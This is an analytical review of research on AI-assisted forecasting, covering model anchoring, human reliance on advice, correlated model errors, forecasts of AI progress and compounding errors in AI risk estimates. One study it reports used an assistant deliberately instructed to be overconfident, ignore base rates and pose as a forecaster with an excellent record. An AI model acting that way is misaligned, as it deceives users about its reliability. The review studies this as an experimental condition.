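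Repetition in text may explain anchoring in language models better than imitation of anchored human judgements does. A number that appears once in a document is more likely than most to appear again, so training a model to predict text can teach it to favour numbers already in the text. This habit would come from human text and push estimates in the same direction as human anchoring, so it would count as inherited. But a model could learn it from documents that contain no estimates, such as invoices and football reports, so removing every anchored human judgement from the training data would not eliminate it.

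## What a biased assistant does to the person who consults it

A model's errors do harm only if people act on them, and users may recognise a bad forecast and ignore it. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, tested this by giving some people an assistant instructed to be overconfident and neglect base rates.

### A good assistant, a biased one and one that would not forecast

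The researchers recruited 1,152 people online in November 2023 and analysed the answers of 991, leaving out those who failed an attention check or never used their assistant. Participants forecast six quantities for the end of December, with cash prizes for accuracy. They had to send the assistant at least one message and could then use it as much or as little as they liked. Each person got one of three assistants:

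- The good assistant was GPT-4-Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, with instructions to start from a reference class and its base rate, adjust for the details, and give a range.
- The biased assistant was the same model, with instructions to ignore base rates, take an extreme position, admit no doubt, and pose as a forecaster with an excellent record.
- The control was an older and much weaker OpenAI model, with instructions not to forecast at all.

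The researchers also asked the first two assistants for forecasts without a participant involved. The table compares those forecasts with the average errors of the people in each group. The errors are in units of the control group's standard deviation on each question, after the researchers limited the most extreme values.

| Quantity | Good assistant's own forecast | Biased assistant's own forecast | Error, control | Error, good assistant | Error, biased assistant |
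|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US transport share index | 6% too low | 13% too high | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Migrants reaching Europe by sea | 20% too high | 471% too high | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Computing rate of the bitcoin network | 49% too low | 57% too high | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Commercial flights | 4% too low | 46% too high | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| New AI papers | 55% too low | 322% too high | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
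| Roubles per dollar | 15% too low | 70% too high | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Average | | | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

People with the good assistant had errors 24% smaller than the control group's, and people with the biased assistant had errors 28% smaller. The difference between the two could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39).

The bitcoin question had a large effect on this result. Many people seem to have entered bitcoin's price in dollars instead of the network's computing rate, which is a far larger number. The median answer in the biased group was about 100,000 times higher than in the other groups, which put it much closer to the truth. Without this question, the good assistant reduced errors by 41% and the biased one by 29%, a significant difference. The researchers had not planned to leave the question out, but the confusion over units is a good reason to do so.

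### Why bad advice may have helped

Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers with a capable model made people think harder. A simpler explanation is that even a bad forecast can have roughly the right number of digits. Suppose the true number of flights is 100,000 and someone would have guessed two million. An assistant whose forecast is 46% too high answers 146,000, and a person who copies it cuts the error from 1.9 million to 46,000. The detailed results support this, since most of the biased group's advantage came from fewer errors large enough to reach the limit set for extreme values.

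Opposite errors may also have cancelled out, since the biased assistant's forecasts were too high on all six questions. If someone would have guessed 20% too low on the share index, moving halfway to a forecast 13% too high would leave them 3.5% too low, while moving halfway to one 6% too low would leave them 13% too low. This could explain why the biased assistant's users did better on that question even though its forecast was worse. It is a guess, because the table gives the size of people's errors but not their direction.

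No group in the experiment worked without AI, so the result does not show that a biased assistant is better than none. The control assistant was a weaker model and did not give numbers, and either difference could account for the gains. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, also notes that the experiment does not isolate the cause of the gains. The researchers argue that the weak model gave little advantage over having no assistant, but if it distracted or misled people, the experiment overstates the gains over working without AI. A fourth group using GPT-4-Turbo with instructions not to forecast would have shown how much the numbers contributed.

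With only six questions, removing one changes which assistant looks better, and recruiting more participants would not have fixed that. All six asked for quantities on which a guess can be wrong by a factor of a thousand. A probability can't be wrong by more than 100 points, so a rough number from an assistant has less error to correct. The biased assistant's errors were also exaggerated, and people may find it easier to reject a forecast of nearly six times the true number of migrants than a probability that is ten points too high. GPT-4-Turbo had no web access and is now long out of date.

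### Ten forecasters and one model

An assistant can improve each person's forecast and still make the group's average worse, just as a market price can when several assistants all see it. Suppose the right probability for an event is 40%, and ten people working alone answer

10, 20, 25, 30, 35, 45, 50, 55, 60 and 70%.

They are wrong by 16 points on average, but their mistakes cancel and the mean is exactly 40%. Now they all consult a model that says 60%, and each moves halfway towards it:

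35, 40, 42.5, 45, 47.5, 52.5, 55, 57.5, 60 and 65%.

The average person's forecast is now off by only 11 points, but the mean forecast has risen to 50% because every forecast now includes half of the model's 20-point error.

The next table extends the example to larger groups. Each person working alone and each model is typically off by 20 points, independently of the others. In the third and fourth columns, everyone moves halfway towards a model's forecast. In the last column, people forecast alone, and someone then combines their average with one model's forecast, using the best weight.

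| People | No model | All consult the same model | Each consults a different model, errors correlated at 0.5 | Average of people, then one model added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 14.1 | 14.1 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 10.5 | 8.1 | 6.0 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 7.2 | 2.0 |

Consulting the model is clearly worthwhile for one person forecasting alone. But when ten people consult it and their forecasts are averaged, the typical error of the average rises from 6.3 points to 10.5. With a hundred people, the error is five times what it would be without the model. Using different models helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

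*AI-Augmented Predictions* tested for this harm by comparing medians. Over all six questions, the median-based error was 0.55 in the control group, 0.52 with the good assistant and 0.41 with the biased one. Without the bitcoin question, the figures were 0.15, 0.11 and 0.28. On those five questions, people with the biased assistant had a smaller average error than the control group (0.47 against 0.67) but a median-based error nearly twice as large. Wild guesses have little effect on a median, so preventing them does little to improve it, but the median still shifts when an assistant pushes most people the same way.

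The researchers concluded that the assistants did not consistently reduce the accuracy of group forecasts, and they drew no firm conclusion beyond that. They tested accuracy and did not directly measure how similar the forecasts had become. It is also unclear from the paper whether the medians are of people's forecasts or of their errors, and only a median of forecasts would show what a group gains by pooling its answers.

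Averaging forecasts works only when their errors are weakly correlated, which Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, distinguishes from the forecasts simply being spread out. Ten forecasts can range from 50% to 90% and all be too high, in which case their average is too high as well.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro had an average correlation of 0.77. Taken at face value, that correlation implies that consulting all three would be about as useful as consulting 1.2 independent models.

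That correlation exaggerates the similarity between the models, because the study measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and all three models faced the same outcomes. Suppose two forecasters independently pick random numbers around 50%, with a standard deviation of ten points, and half of the events happen. Both forecasts will usually be far too low when an event happens and far too high when it doesn't, so their errors will have a correlation of about 0.96.

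Experiments in which models exchange forecasts also suggest that copies of one model add little. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025) put models in groups of three to forecast 202 Metaculus questions, then showed each model the others' forecasts and reasoning. Groups of three copies of the same model gained nothing, while mixed groups gained in one of two set-ups. Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, also found that only groups of different models benefited.

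*The Oracle's Fingerprint* also tested whether the models influenced people, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Between then and February 2023, the community's forecasts moved slightly towards those the three models would give. After the analysis accounted for everyone moving towards the truth, the remaining shift was 2.3% of the gap between the community and the models, with a 95% interval from −2.7% to 7.3%. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size. There was also little influence to detect, because few forecasters can have relied on ChatGPT within about two months of its release, and none of the three models existed yet.

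### How far people move towards the model's number

In recent experiments, people who saw a recommendation typically moved their own forecasts about halfway towards it. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) had 69 people on a university course play a city manager who forecasts quantities such as grant applications. Each person made a forecast, saw a recommendation and gave a final answer. The researchers had written the recommendations in advance and labelled them as coming from either an AI or a human expert.

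Pooling all the answers gave an estimated weight of 0.65 on a recommendation labelled as the city's own AI system, and 0.55 on one labelled as a personal AI assistant or a human expert. Someone who forecast 40 and then saw a recommendation of 60 would end at 53 in the first case and 51 in the second. Averaging person by person gave lower weights, between 0.38 and 0.44. The pooled method counts large disagreements more heavily, so people may have moved proportionally further when the recommendation was further from their own forecast. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology experts, found that final estimates gave a weight of 0.55 to the expert's own earlier number and 0.44 to the AI's.

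Moving halfway toward advice is sensible if the advice is about as good as one's own judgement, but people are not very good at telling when it is. *Taking Advice from ChatGPT* (Zhang, 2023) found that students gave a GPT model's advice about the same weight whether it was right or wrong. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), talking to a model made people more accurate overall but also more confident in the model's mistakes. The probability they gave to the correct answer rose from 52% to 75%, and the probability they gave to the model's answer rose from 53% to 81%.

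Writing down one's own estimate before asking is common advice, but it did not protect the executives studied by Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) in *Research*, a Harvard Business Review article. Nearly 300 executives forecast Nvidia's share price, and Dataconomy's *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (2025) adds that each first made a private forecast for one month ahead. Those who then consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic, more overconfident and less accurate, while those who talked to colleagues became more cautious and improved. However, the loss of accuracy rests on one share in one month, and the optimists would have done better if the price had soared.

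None of these experiments randomly assigned some people to forecast before seeing the AI's number and others to forecast only afterwards. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) comes closest, but it tested ordinary anchors, not AI advice. People read background information either before or after seeing a number. If the number was 100 and the truth was 200, the average results would correspond to an estimate of about 151 for people who saw the number first and 168 for those who read the background first. Forming a view first apparently reduces the number's influence but doesn't eliminate it.

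The order in which people make their own estimates and consult the model may matter more for a group. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) studied people writing metaphors. Variety across writers fell when AI supplied the ideas, but stayed near its usual level when people supplied them and AI only refined the wording. If forecasters record their estimates before consulting the model, the group can also average those estimates and add the model's once, as in the last column of the table above.

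### Whether a person and a model together beat the model

Several AI systems now match superforecasters on ForecastBench, so adding a person to an assistant is worthwhile only if the person improves on the assistant's forecasts. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a pilot on 30 live Polymarket questions. People worked in teams of three, with or without a model, but entered their own forecasts. The scores below are Brier scores multiplied by 100, so always answering 50% scores 25.

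| Forecaster | People | Score |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
| People who mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used the model to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 3.8 |
| Four models alone, on average | | 5.5 |
| Market price | | 3.5 |

The 42 people with AI averaged about 13.5, slightly better than people without it and much worse than the models alone. Nine people who reasoned back and forth with the AI beat the models, but Ming sorted participants into styles afterwards, so the result does not show that this style made them accurate. These nine also scored higher on tests of curiosity and intellectual humility, and anyone who looked up the public market price could have scored about as well. Another nine, who used the AI to check an existing guess, did worse than if they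 had always answered 50%, which is a reason not to use the model just to confirm a first estimate.

Combining forecasts by formula has mixed results too. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found that, in a contest to predict which new ventures would succeed, adding the best human's judgements to the best model's was no better than using the model alone. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) found that combining an AI system's forecasts with market prices was more accurate than using the prices alone, even though the system was less accurate than the prices.

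Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, explain why such gains are hard to count on. If a person knows exactly how good a model is, any new information in its forecasts can help. Usually the person does not know, and can be sure of gaining only if

largest possible shared error < weakest possible link between the model's forecasts and the truth × share of noise in the person's own forecasts.

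Suppose the covariance between a model's forecasts and the truth is at least 0.5. If 60% of the variation in a person's forecasts is noise, the covariance between their errors and the model's must stay below 0.3 for the model to help. For a better forecaster, with 20% noise, it must stay below 0.1. A model that has learned people's mistakes is therefore least likely to help the people who forecast well.

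Byun and Wilder also tried to make models err differently from people when forecasting the results of 43 social science experiments. With a plain prompt, the model's errors had a correlation of 0.22 with people's, and adding the model's forecasts reduced the squared error of people's calibrated forecasts by about 3%. A prompt that asked for contrarian reasoning changed the correlation to −0.34. The model's own squared error rose by 23%, but adding its forecasts now reduced people's error by about 6%.

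## Forecasting the progress of AI with AI

The best forecasting systems now roughly match superforecasters on ordinary questions. But superforecasters have a poor record on questions about AI, so a system that only matches them there would probably underestimate AI progress.

### How people have done

In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects including AI, climate technology and nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities the participants had assigned to four outcomes that AI later achieved. Three are scores on the standard tests MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth is gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad,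 which AI systems reached in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same rapid improvement in language models contributed to all four outcomes in the table, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. Multiplying the superforecasters' four probabilities gives about 1 in 32,000, but that figure would count heavily against them only if the outcomes were independent.

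*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes an earlier surprise of this kind. In a 2021 forecasting contest, the best score on MATH was 50.3%, much higher than forecasters had thought likely. But forecasters have overestimated progress in some other technologies. In the 2022 tournament, they expected green hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and direct capture of carbon dioxide from the air to be at least 30 times larger. Across all 38 questions resolved so far, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend.

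The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing group of experts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In late 2025 the panel's median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems, LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The set has only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 solved five. The earlier leaders had solved one each but three between them, so AI capabilities improved less than the rise in the top score suggests.

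LEAP also asked about the 80% time horizon, a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It is the length of software task, in hours of work for a human expert, that a model completes 80% of the time. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that on 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. That result accounted for almost all the growth the median expert had expected by the end of the year.

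LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts in August and September 2025 whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of a short list of famous problems in mathematics. Bazir gives their answers as 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A year later OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, found by about 10,000 AI agents (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*, September 2026). This is only one case, and events with a 20% chance do happen, but it is consistent with the other cases.

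One contrary result comes from the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, which reports that the combined forecast in a survey for 2025 was about right on benchmarks but too low on AI companies' revenue. So it would be rash to raise human forecasts of benchmark scores automatically.

### Advances that models did not see coming

In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested how well six models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, forecast scientific advances. Their test, CUSP, is built from 4,760 advances published between January 2024 and March 2026, about a quarter of them in AI. Given four possible methods, the models were good at picking the one that would lead to an advance, with GPT-5.4 right 79% of the time. But the models were close to chance at judging whether an advance would happen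 at all.

The second finding is less alarming than it sounds because of how the researchers made the questions. They based one question on a real advance, a one-micrometre film that blocks about 70 decibels of electromagnetic interference, and its answer is "yes". They then raised the figure to 75 decibels, which the film had not reached, and gave that version the answer "no". Someone asked in advance could hardly know that the film would reach 70 decibels but not 75, and so ought to give the two versions similar probabilities.

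The six models said "yes" to real and altered advances at roughly the same rate. GPT-5.4 said "yes" to 63.5% of the real advances and 60.3% of the altered ones. Llama 3.3 said "yes" to more than 90% of both, and gpt-oss-20b to about 20% of both. Because there were more altered advances than real ones, always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time, which is more often than any of the six models.

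The scoring can even penalize good use of a base rate. One question asked whether researchers would show, by December 2025, that a particular kind of opioid drug strengthens pain relief in mice without further harm to breathing or the heart. GPT-5.4 answered "no", reasoning that such a narrow finding was unlikely to appear by then. This is the right way to treat a claim with many conditions, as the conjunction rule requires. But every unaltered claim in CUSP came true, so the answer was marked wrong.

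In a small comparison covering 100 AI-related events, people answered 73% of the feasibility questions correctly and GPT-4o answered 52.5%, given the same background material. This is some evidence that the task is possible. However, many of the events had already happened when the people took part. Wu and colleagues told them to skip anything they recognised, but someone who has followed AI since 2024 knows roughly how far it has come, even without recognising a particular paper.

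### Why the predicted dates look late

In CUSP, the models also predicted when each advance would become public. All six gave dates that were too late on average. The table covers only events that happened after each model's training data ended.

| Model | Training data ends | Average predicted date | Months from end of training to that date | Average lateness, in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | February 2028 | 52 | 35.9 |
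| Llama 3.3 | December 2023 | July 2025 | 19 | 4.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | June 2024 | June 2027 | 36 | 25.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | July 2024 | August 2026 | 25 | 15.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | January 2025 | June 2026 | 17 | 12.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 | 9.5 |

Wu and colleagues call this a systematic bias towards caution. But the set contains only advances that had occurred by March 2026, and that alone can make sound forecasts look too late. Suppose 100 possible advances will arrive evenly over the next five years, and nobody can predict their order. The best single guess for each is 30 months. Someone who checks after 18 months will find 30 advances, which took nine months on average, and conclude that the forecasts were 21 months too late. The other 70 will take 39 months on average, nine months longer than forecast, so the errors cancel out over all 100.

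The problem is most extreme for GPT-5.4. The advances it was asked about all came within about seven months of the end of its training, so a guess could be early by a few months at most but late by many years. Even GPT-4o's average of 52 months would be correct if the advances it was asked about were spread evenly over the next 104 months.

To test this fairly, researchers would list possible advances beforehand, ask models for the probability that each arrives by several dates, and later count how many had arrived by each date, keeping those that never arrived in the total. Without such a list, we can't tell from CUSP's figures whether the models have a real bias towards lateness.

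Llama 3.3 predicted dates best of the six models, though it was the weakest at choosing methods. Its dates clustered around the middle of 2025, which happened to be near the middle of the period covered. Wu and colleagues call this an "anchor-point effect", but it is not anchoring in the usual sense, because no number in the prompt caused it.

### Predicting machine-learning experiments

The same kind of selection affects a finding about much smaller steps in AI progress. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had three models propose and make 288 changes to programs that solve machine-learning tasks, such as recognising dog breeds or estimating taxi fares. Half of the changes were meant to improve the programs and half to make them worse. Five models then predicted each new score from the task, the code, its current score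 and the proposed change. The analysis covers 269 of the changes.

In the table, R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a linear fit on the other explains. The third column comes from the paper. The fourth follows from it because R² equals the product of the slopes of two fitted lines, prediction against outcome and outcome against prediction.

| Model | R² | Predicted change for each point of actual change | Actual change for each point of predicted change | Direction right |
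|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 69% |

Bansal and colleagues conclude from the third column that every model underestimates how much a change will matter. When a change turned out to be large, the models had predicted something smaller, but this happens to any forecaster with incomplete information because the largest outcomes are partly due to luck. Even an ideal forecaster with an R² of 0.49 would have 0.49 in the third column and 1 in the fourth.

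The fourth column is the relevant one for someone deciding which experiment to run, because they know the prediction but not the outcome. It shows the opposite pattern, with all five models overestimating the gains from changes they rated highly. When Opus 5.5 predicted a gain of one point, the actual gain averaged 0.8.

The models' predictions are still useful for choosing between ideas. The researchers estimate that the idea Opus 5.5 ranks first yields about 70% of the gain from the best idea. They also found no sign that models favoured their own ideas.

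Models can also forecast the rest of an experiment that has already begun. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, showed 11 models the first fifth of a training run, with its settings and code, and asked them to predict the rest. On smooth curves, the best model did slightly better than the best curve-fitting program. On a scale where 0 means repeating the last value and 1 means a perfect forecast, the model scored 0.66 and the program 0.62. On the noisier curves of reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards, the scores were 0.43 and 0.13. But neither the models nor the other methods could reliably predict which runs would fail.

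Newer models have not been consistently better at forecasting what researchers will work on next. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang et al., 2026) compared models' ranked ideas with later papers on 52 topics. The older Qwen2.5 models scored above GPT-4.1, and the newer Qwen3.5 scored below it. Qwen2.5 also made broader forecasts, which are easier to fulfil for the same reason that "bank teller" is more probable than "feminist bank teller". The study does not establish how much of Qwen2.5's advantage came from this breadth.

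### Old information as a rival explanation

A model's training ends months before anyone uses it, and AI progresses fast enough for those months to affect a forecast. Suppose the best score on a benchmark rises by two points a month. It is 60% when a model's training ends and 84% a year later, when a user asks how soon it will reach 90%. The right answer is three months, but a model that assumes the score is still 60% will answer 15 months. The 12-month error comes from the year of progress the model missed, not from biased reasoning.

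The date predictions in CUSP fit this explanation fairly well. Apart from Llama 3.3, models with more recent training data predicted dates that were less late. But those models were also generally more capable, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the newer data.

Wu and colleagues tried to separate missing knowledge from other causes of error by giving three models web search limited to material from before a cutoff date. They scored the models' dates from 0 to 1, with 1 for the exact month. On events after GPT-5.4's training ended, the model scored 0.24 without search, 0.31 with limited search and 0.75 with unlimited search, which could find the answer. They infer that missing knowledge explains only a small part of the problem.

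However, the search cutoff was apparently the end of the model's training rather than the day before each event. On events from before its training ended, GPT-5.4 scored 0.72 with limited search and 0.75 with unlimited search, so the limited search must have been able to find many of those answers. On later events, then, limited search helped the model look up old news but provided nothing from the months between the cutoff and the event. The old-information explanation is about those months, so the experiment does not rule it out.

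Telling a current model to pretend that it is still 2024 does not solve the problem either. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used 477 forecasting questions to compare models told to ignore what they knew about past events with models that did not know about them. A 52% gap in performance remained. Models trained for reasoning were worse at pretending, even when their written reasoning did not mention later events.

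A simpler approach is to put the latest figure in the question, as Wu and colleagues did in a set of direct forecasts about AI. In one question, they told the models that the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of how well AI agents operate a computer, was 79.6% in April 2026, and asked when it would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% in May, earlier than all six models had predicted. Outdated knowledge of the score can't explain this error, but outdated knowledge of the pace of improvement might, and the result comes from only one question.

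The same models forecast the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many subjects. The record without tools rose from 21.6% in June 2025 to 56.8% in April 2026, or about 3.5 points a month. At that rate, it would reach 78% in October 2026. Extending the trend in log-odds, which slows the rise as the score nears 100%, gives 77%. The six forecasts ranged from 59% to 68% for October 2026 and from 62% to 74% for October 2027. Even the highest forecast for October 2026 implied about half the recent rate of progress.

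A slowdown is possible, especially if some of the remaining questions are flawed. But some of the forecasts contradict each other, because a record can't fall. DeepSeek R1 put the record at 64% in April 2027 and 62% six months later, and gpt-oss-20b forecast that the record with tools would fall from 75% to 73%. These models made one forecast for each date without making them consistent, as often happens when related questions are asked separately.

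### Growth that may break

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that models made the opposite mistake, and that more capable models made it more. They asked up to 30 models to forecast quantities that grow faster and faster and may then collapse. Each forecast consisted of five numbers, including a 90th percentile, which the outcome should stay below nine times in ten. They ranked the models by general capability and by accuracy, then correlated the two rankings. A correlation of +1 would mean that more capable models always forecast better, and −1 that they always forecast worse.

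| Series | Correlation of capability with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Simulated strategy game, shortest horizon | +0.67 |
| Simulated strategy game, longest horizon | −0.42 |
| Synthetic epidemics, ended by an intervention | −0.62 |
| Steady straight-line growth with similar crashes | +0.61 |
| US measles seasons, 1928–1962, 20 weeks ahead | −0.41 |

Crashes in the straight lines did not mislead the capable models, but crashes after accelerating growth in the synthetic epidemics did. These models detected the growth and raised their upper estimates to follow it, but barely moved their lower estimates. After the crash, the upper estimates were far above the outcome.

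Data on COVID-19, house prices before 2008 and hyperinflation gave similar results, but the researchers had chosen those cases because the growth trend broke. The measles data are better evidence because they include every usable season, severe or not.

Telling the models what they were forecasting helped in some cases. Naming the country and start date reversed the effect for COVID-19, from −0.49 to +0.39, but made no difference for hyperinflation. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stabilise Brazil's prices but still followed the trend, and gave median estimates about seven million times too high.

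Yes/no questions hide this failure. Suppose an epidemic stands at 1,000 cases a day, and two forecasters both give a 70% chance that it will be above 1,000 next month. One puts the 90th percentile at 5,000 and the other at 50,000. The epidemic breaks and the count falls to 500. On the yes/no question both get a Brier score of 0.49. The usual penalty for a 90th percentile that is too high is a tenth of the gap, which gives

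- 0.1 × (5,000 − 500) = 450 for the cautious forecaster
- 0.1 × (50,000 − 500) = 4,950 for the bold one.

In the simulated game, the correlation on yes/no questions was +0.45. It stayed positive when the researchers derived yes/no forecasts from the models' own percentiles, so the form of the question was not the cause. Metaculus and ForecastBench mostly ask about a single threshold or event, so a system could rank highly there and still give very inaccurate upper estimates.

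A high upper estimate can be reasonable. The penalty for a 90th percentile that is too low is nine-tenths of the gap, so if the count had reached 50,000, the penalty would have been 40,500 for the cautious forecast of 5,000 and zero for the bold forecast of 50,000. If one epidemic in ten reaches 50,000 and the other nine fall to 500, the two forecasts have the same average penalty. The capable models' estimates were too high because growth continued less often than they implied. The score also penalizes overshooting heavily because it measures error in cases, not ratios. If the outcome is 1,000, a forecast ten times too high misses by 9,000, while one ten times too low misses by 900.

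Merrill and colleagues also compared versions of Llama 3.1. On series that broke, post-training made the error at least ten times larger in 41% of cases for the 70-billion-parameter model and in 63% for the 405-billion-parameter model. This error does not look inherited from people, whose forecasts of AI have mostly been too low.

### Which pattern to expect for AI

The same forecast can contain dates that are too late and upper estimates that are too high. In CUSP's questions, the model reads a description of one advance and predicts a date, while in Merrill's it sees a column of numbers and predicts a range. A model might put its median date for an AI capability too late because the description sounds difficult, and also set its 90th percentile for computing power in 2030 far too high because the past figures double every few months.

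A test score can't exceed 100%, which limits how far a forecast can overshoot, and the models' forecasts for Humanity's Last Exam look cautious. Time horizons, revenue and computing power have no such limit. They have grown at accelerating rates, but shortages of chips, money or electricity could slow them, so they resemble the series on which capable models did worst. In the strategy game and the measles data, more capable models did better at short forecast horizons and worse only at long ones. On the synthetic epidemics they did worse at every horizon, so their ability to detect trends may not improve even forecasts for the next few months.

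Whether an inflated upper estimate turns out to be wrong depends on when growth slows, and people who predicted a slowdown in AI progress have so far mostly predicted it too soon. That record doesn't show that growth will continue, just as rising cases early in an epidemic don't show that cases will keep rising. Models also aren't always cautious about AI. One gave itself an average 62% chance of solving open conjectures but solved only 10%.

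### Choosing a trend and a published forecast

The reference class for a forecast of AI progress is usually a trend, and forecasters have several to choose from. The table shows when METR's 80% time horizon would reach eight hours under different assumptions, and only the two starting points are measurements.

| Starting point | Time to double | Eight hours reached |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 hours, 20 April 2026 | 7 months | September 2027 |
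| 3.1 hours, 8 May 2026 | 7 months | February 2027 |
| 3.1 hours, 8 May 2026 | 12 months | September 2027 |
| 3.1 hours, 8 May 2026 | 36 months | June 2030 |

A model that had not heard of the Mythos result would be nearly seven months late just from that, but the choice of growth rate matters far more. LEAP's median expert expected eight hours by 2030, which means doubling about every three years from 3.1 hours. The same panel's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours, which means doubling about every seven months from 1.5 hours. The two medians may come from different experts, so no single expert may have held both views. Even so, an assistant's answer will be very different depending on which trend it uses.

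Measurements of AI progress are less solid than a smooth curve suggests. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examined the public record for 62 AI systems and found that METR alone supplied 73% of the substantive data points, so an error in its method would affect most of the evidence. Only seven systems had both a METR time horizon and an estimate of the computing power used to train them, which makes it hard to forecast one from the other.

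METR has also revised its tests. For the seven systems measured on both versions, a doubling on the old version corresponded to a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. A trend that doubled every seven months on the old version would double every 5.8 months on the new one, with no change in the systems. A forecaster who joins the two records without adjustment could mistake the change in tests for faster progress.

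A close reference class seems to help models forecast. In Zhao's experiments, adding records of related training runs to the prompt cut the error on smooth curves by 39%, while search and other tools added little. Progress across the whole field has no such set of near-identical cases, but a user can at least give the model the measure's dated history, not just its latest value.

Published forecasts are the most likely source of anchoring. An assistant that searches for AI timelines will find LEAP's median of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, and it may move its estimate towards that year. This would not be anchoring in the strict sense, because a large panel's opinion is informative. But the weight the assistant gives it should depend on how accurate such forecasts have been and how old they are. LEAP's forecast for the 2026 time horizon was nearly out of date before the survey closed.

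The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such intelligence exists, and named 2050 as the median year if that happens. The chance of reaching it by 2050 is therefore closer to 40% (0.8 × 0.5) than 50%. The definition is also strict, requiring the system to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. An assistant would be wrong to reuse the 2050 date for a question with a looser definition.

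A researcher could measure this pull the same way as with market prices, by changing only the panel's median year in the prompt, for example from 2050 to 2035. Changing only the survey's date would show whether the model gives less weight to a panel that met before the latest results.

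## Using models to estimate the risks of AI

There are four reasons to expect conjunction errors, base-rate neglect and anchoring to be a bigger problem in forecasts of harm from AI than in forecasts of AI capability. First, risk estimates often multiply many steps, so small errors at each step can become a large one. Second, there are few past cases from which to estimate a base rate. Third, published figures can act as anchors. Fourth, people can check most capability forecasts within a few years, but forecasts of harm may never be scored, so errors can go unnoticed. The evidence is stronger for the first and fourth reasons than for the other two.

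### A small lean at every step

Suppose a catastrophe requires five things to happen, and each has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all five is 0.7⁵, or 17%.

| Probability at each step | Probability of all five |
|---|---|
| 60% | 8% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 80% | 33% |

An assistant that estimates the probability of every step ten percentage points too high doubles the overall risk estimate, and one that estimates every step ten points too low halves it. On a single question, the same error would change the answer by only a seventh.

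Errors compound this strongly only if they are all in the same direction. If each step is off by about ten percentage points at random, the product is typically off by a factor of about 1.4. Averaging repeated runs reduces this random error but not a consistent bias in one direction.

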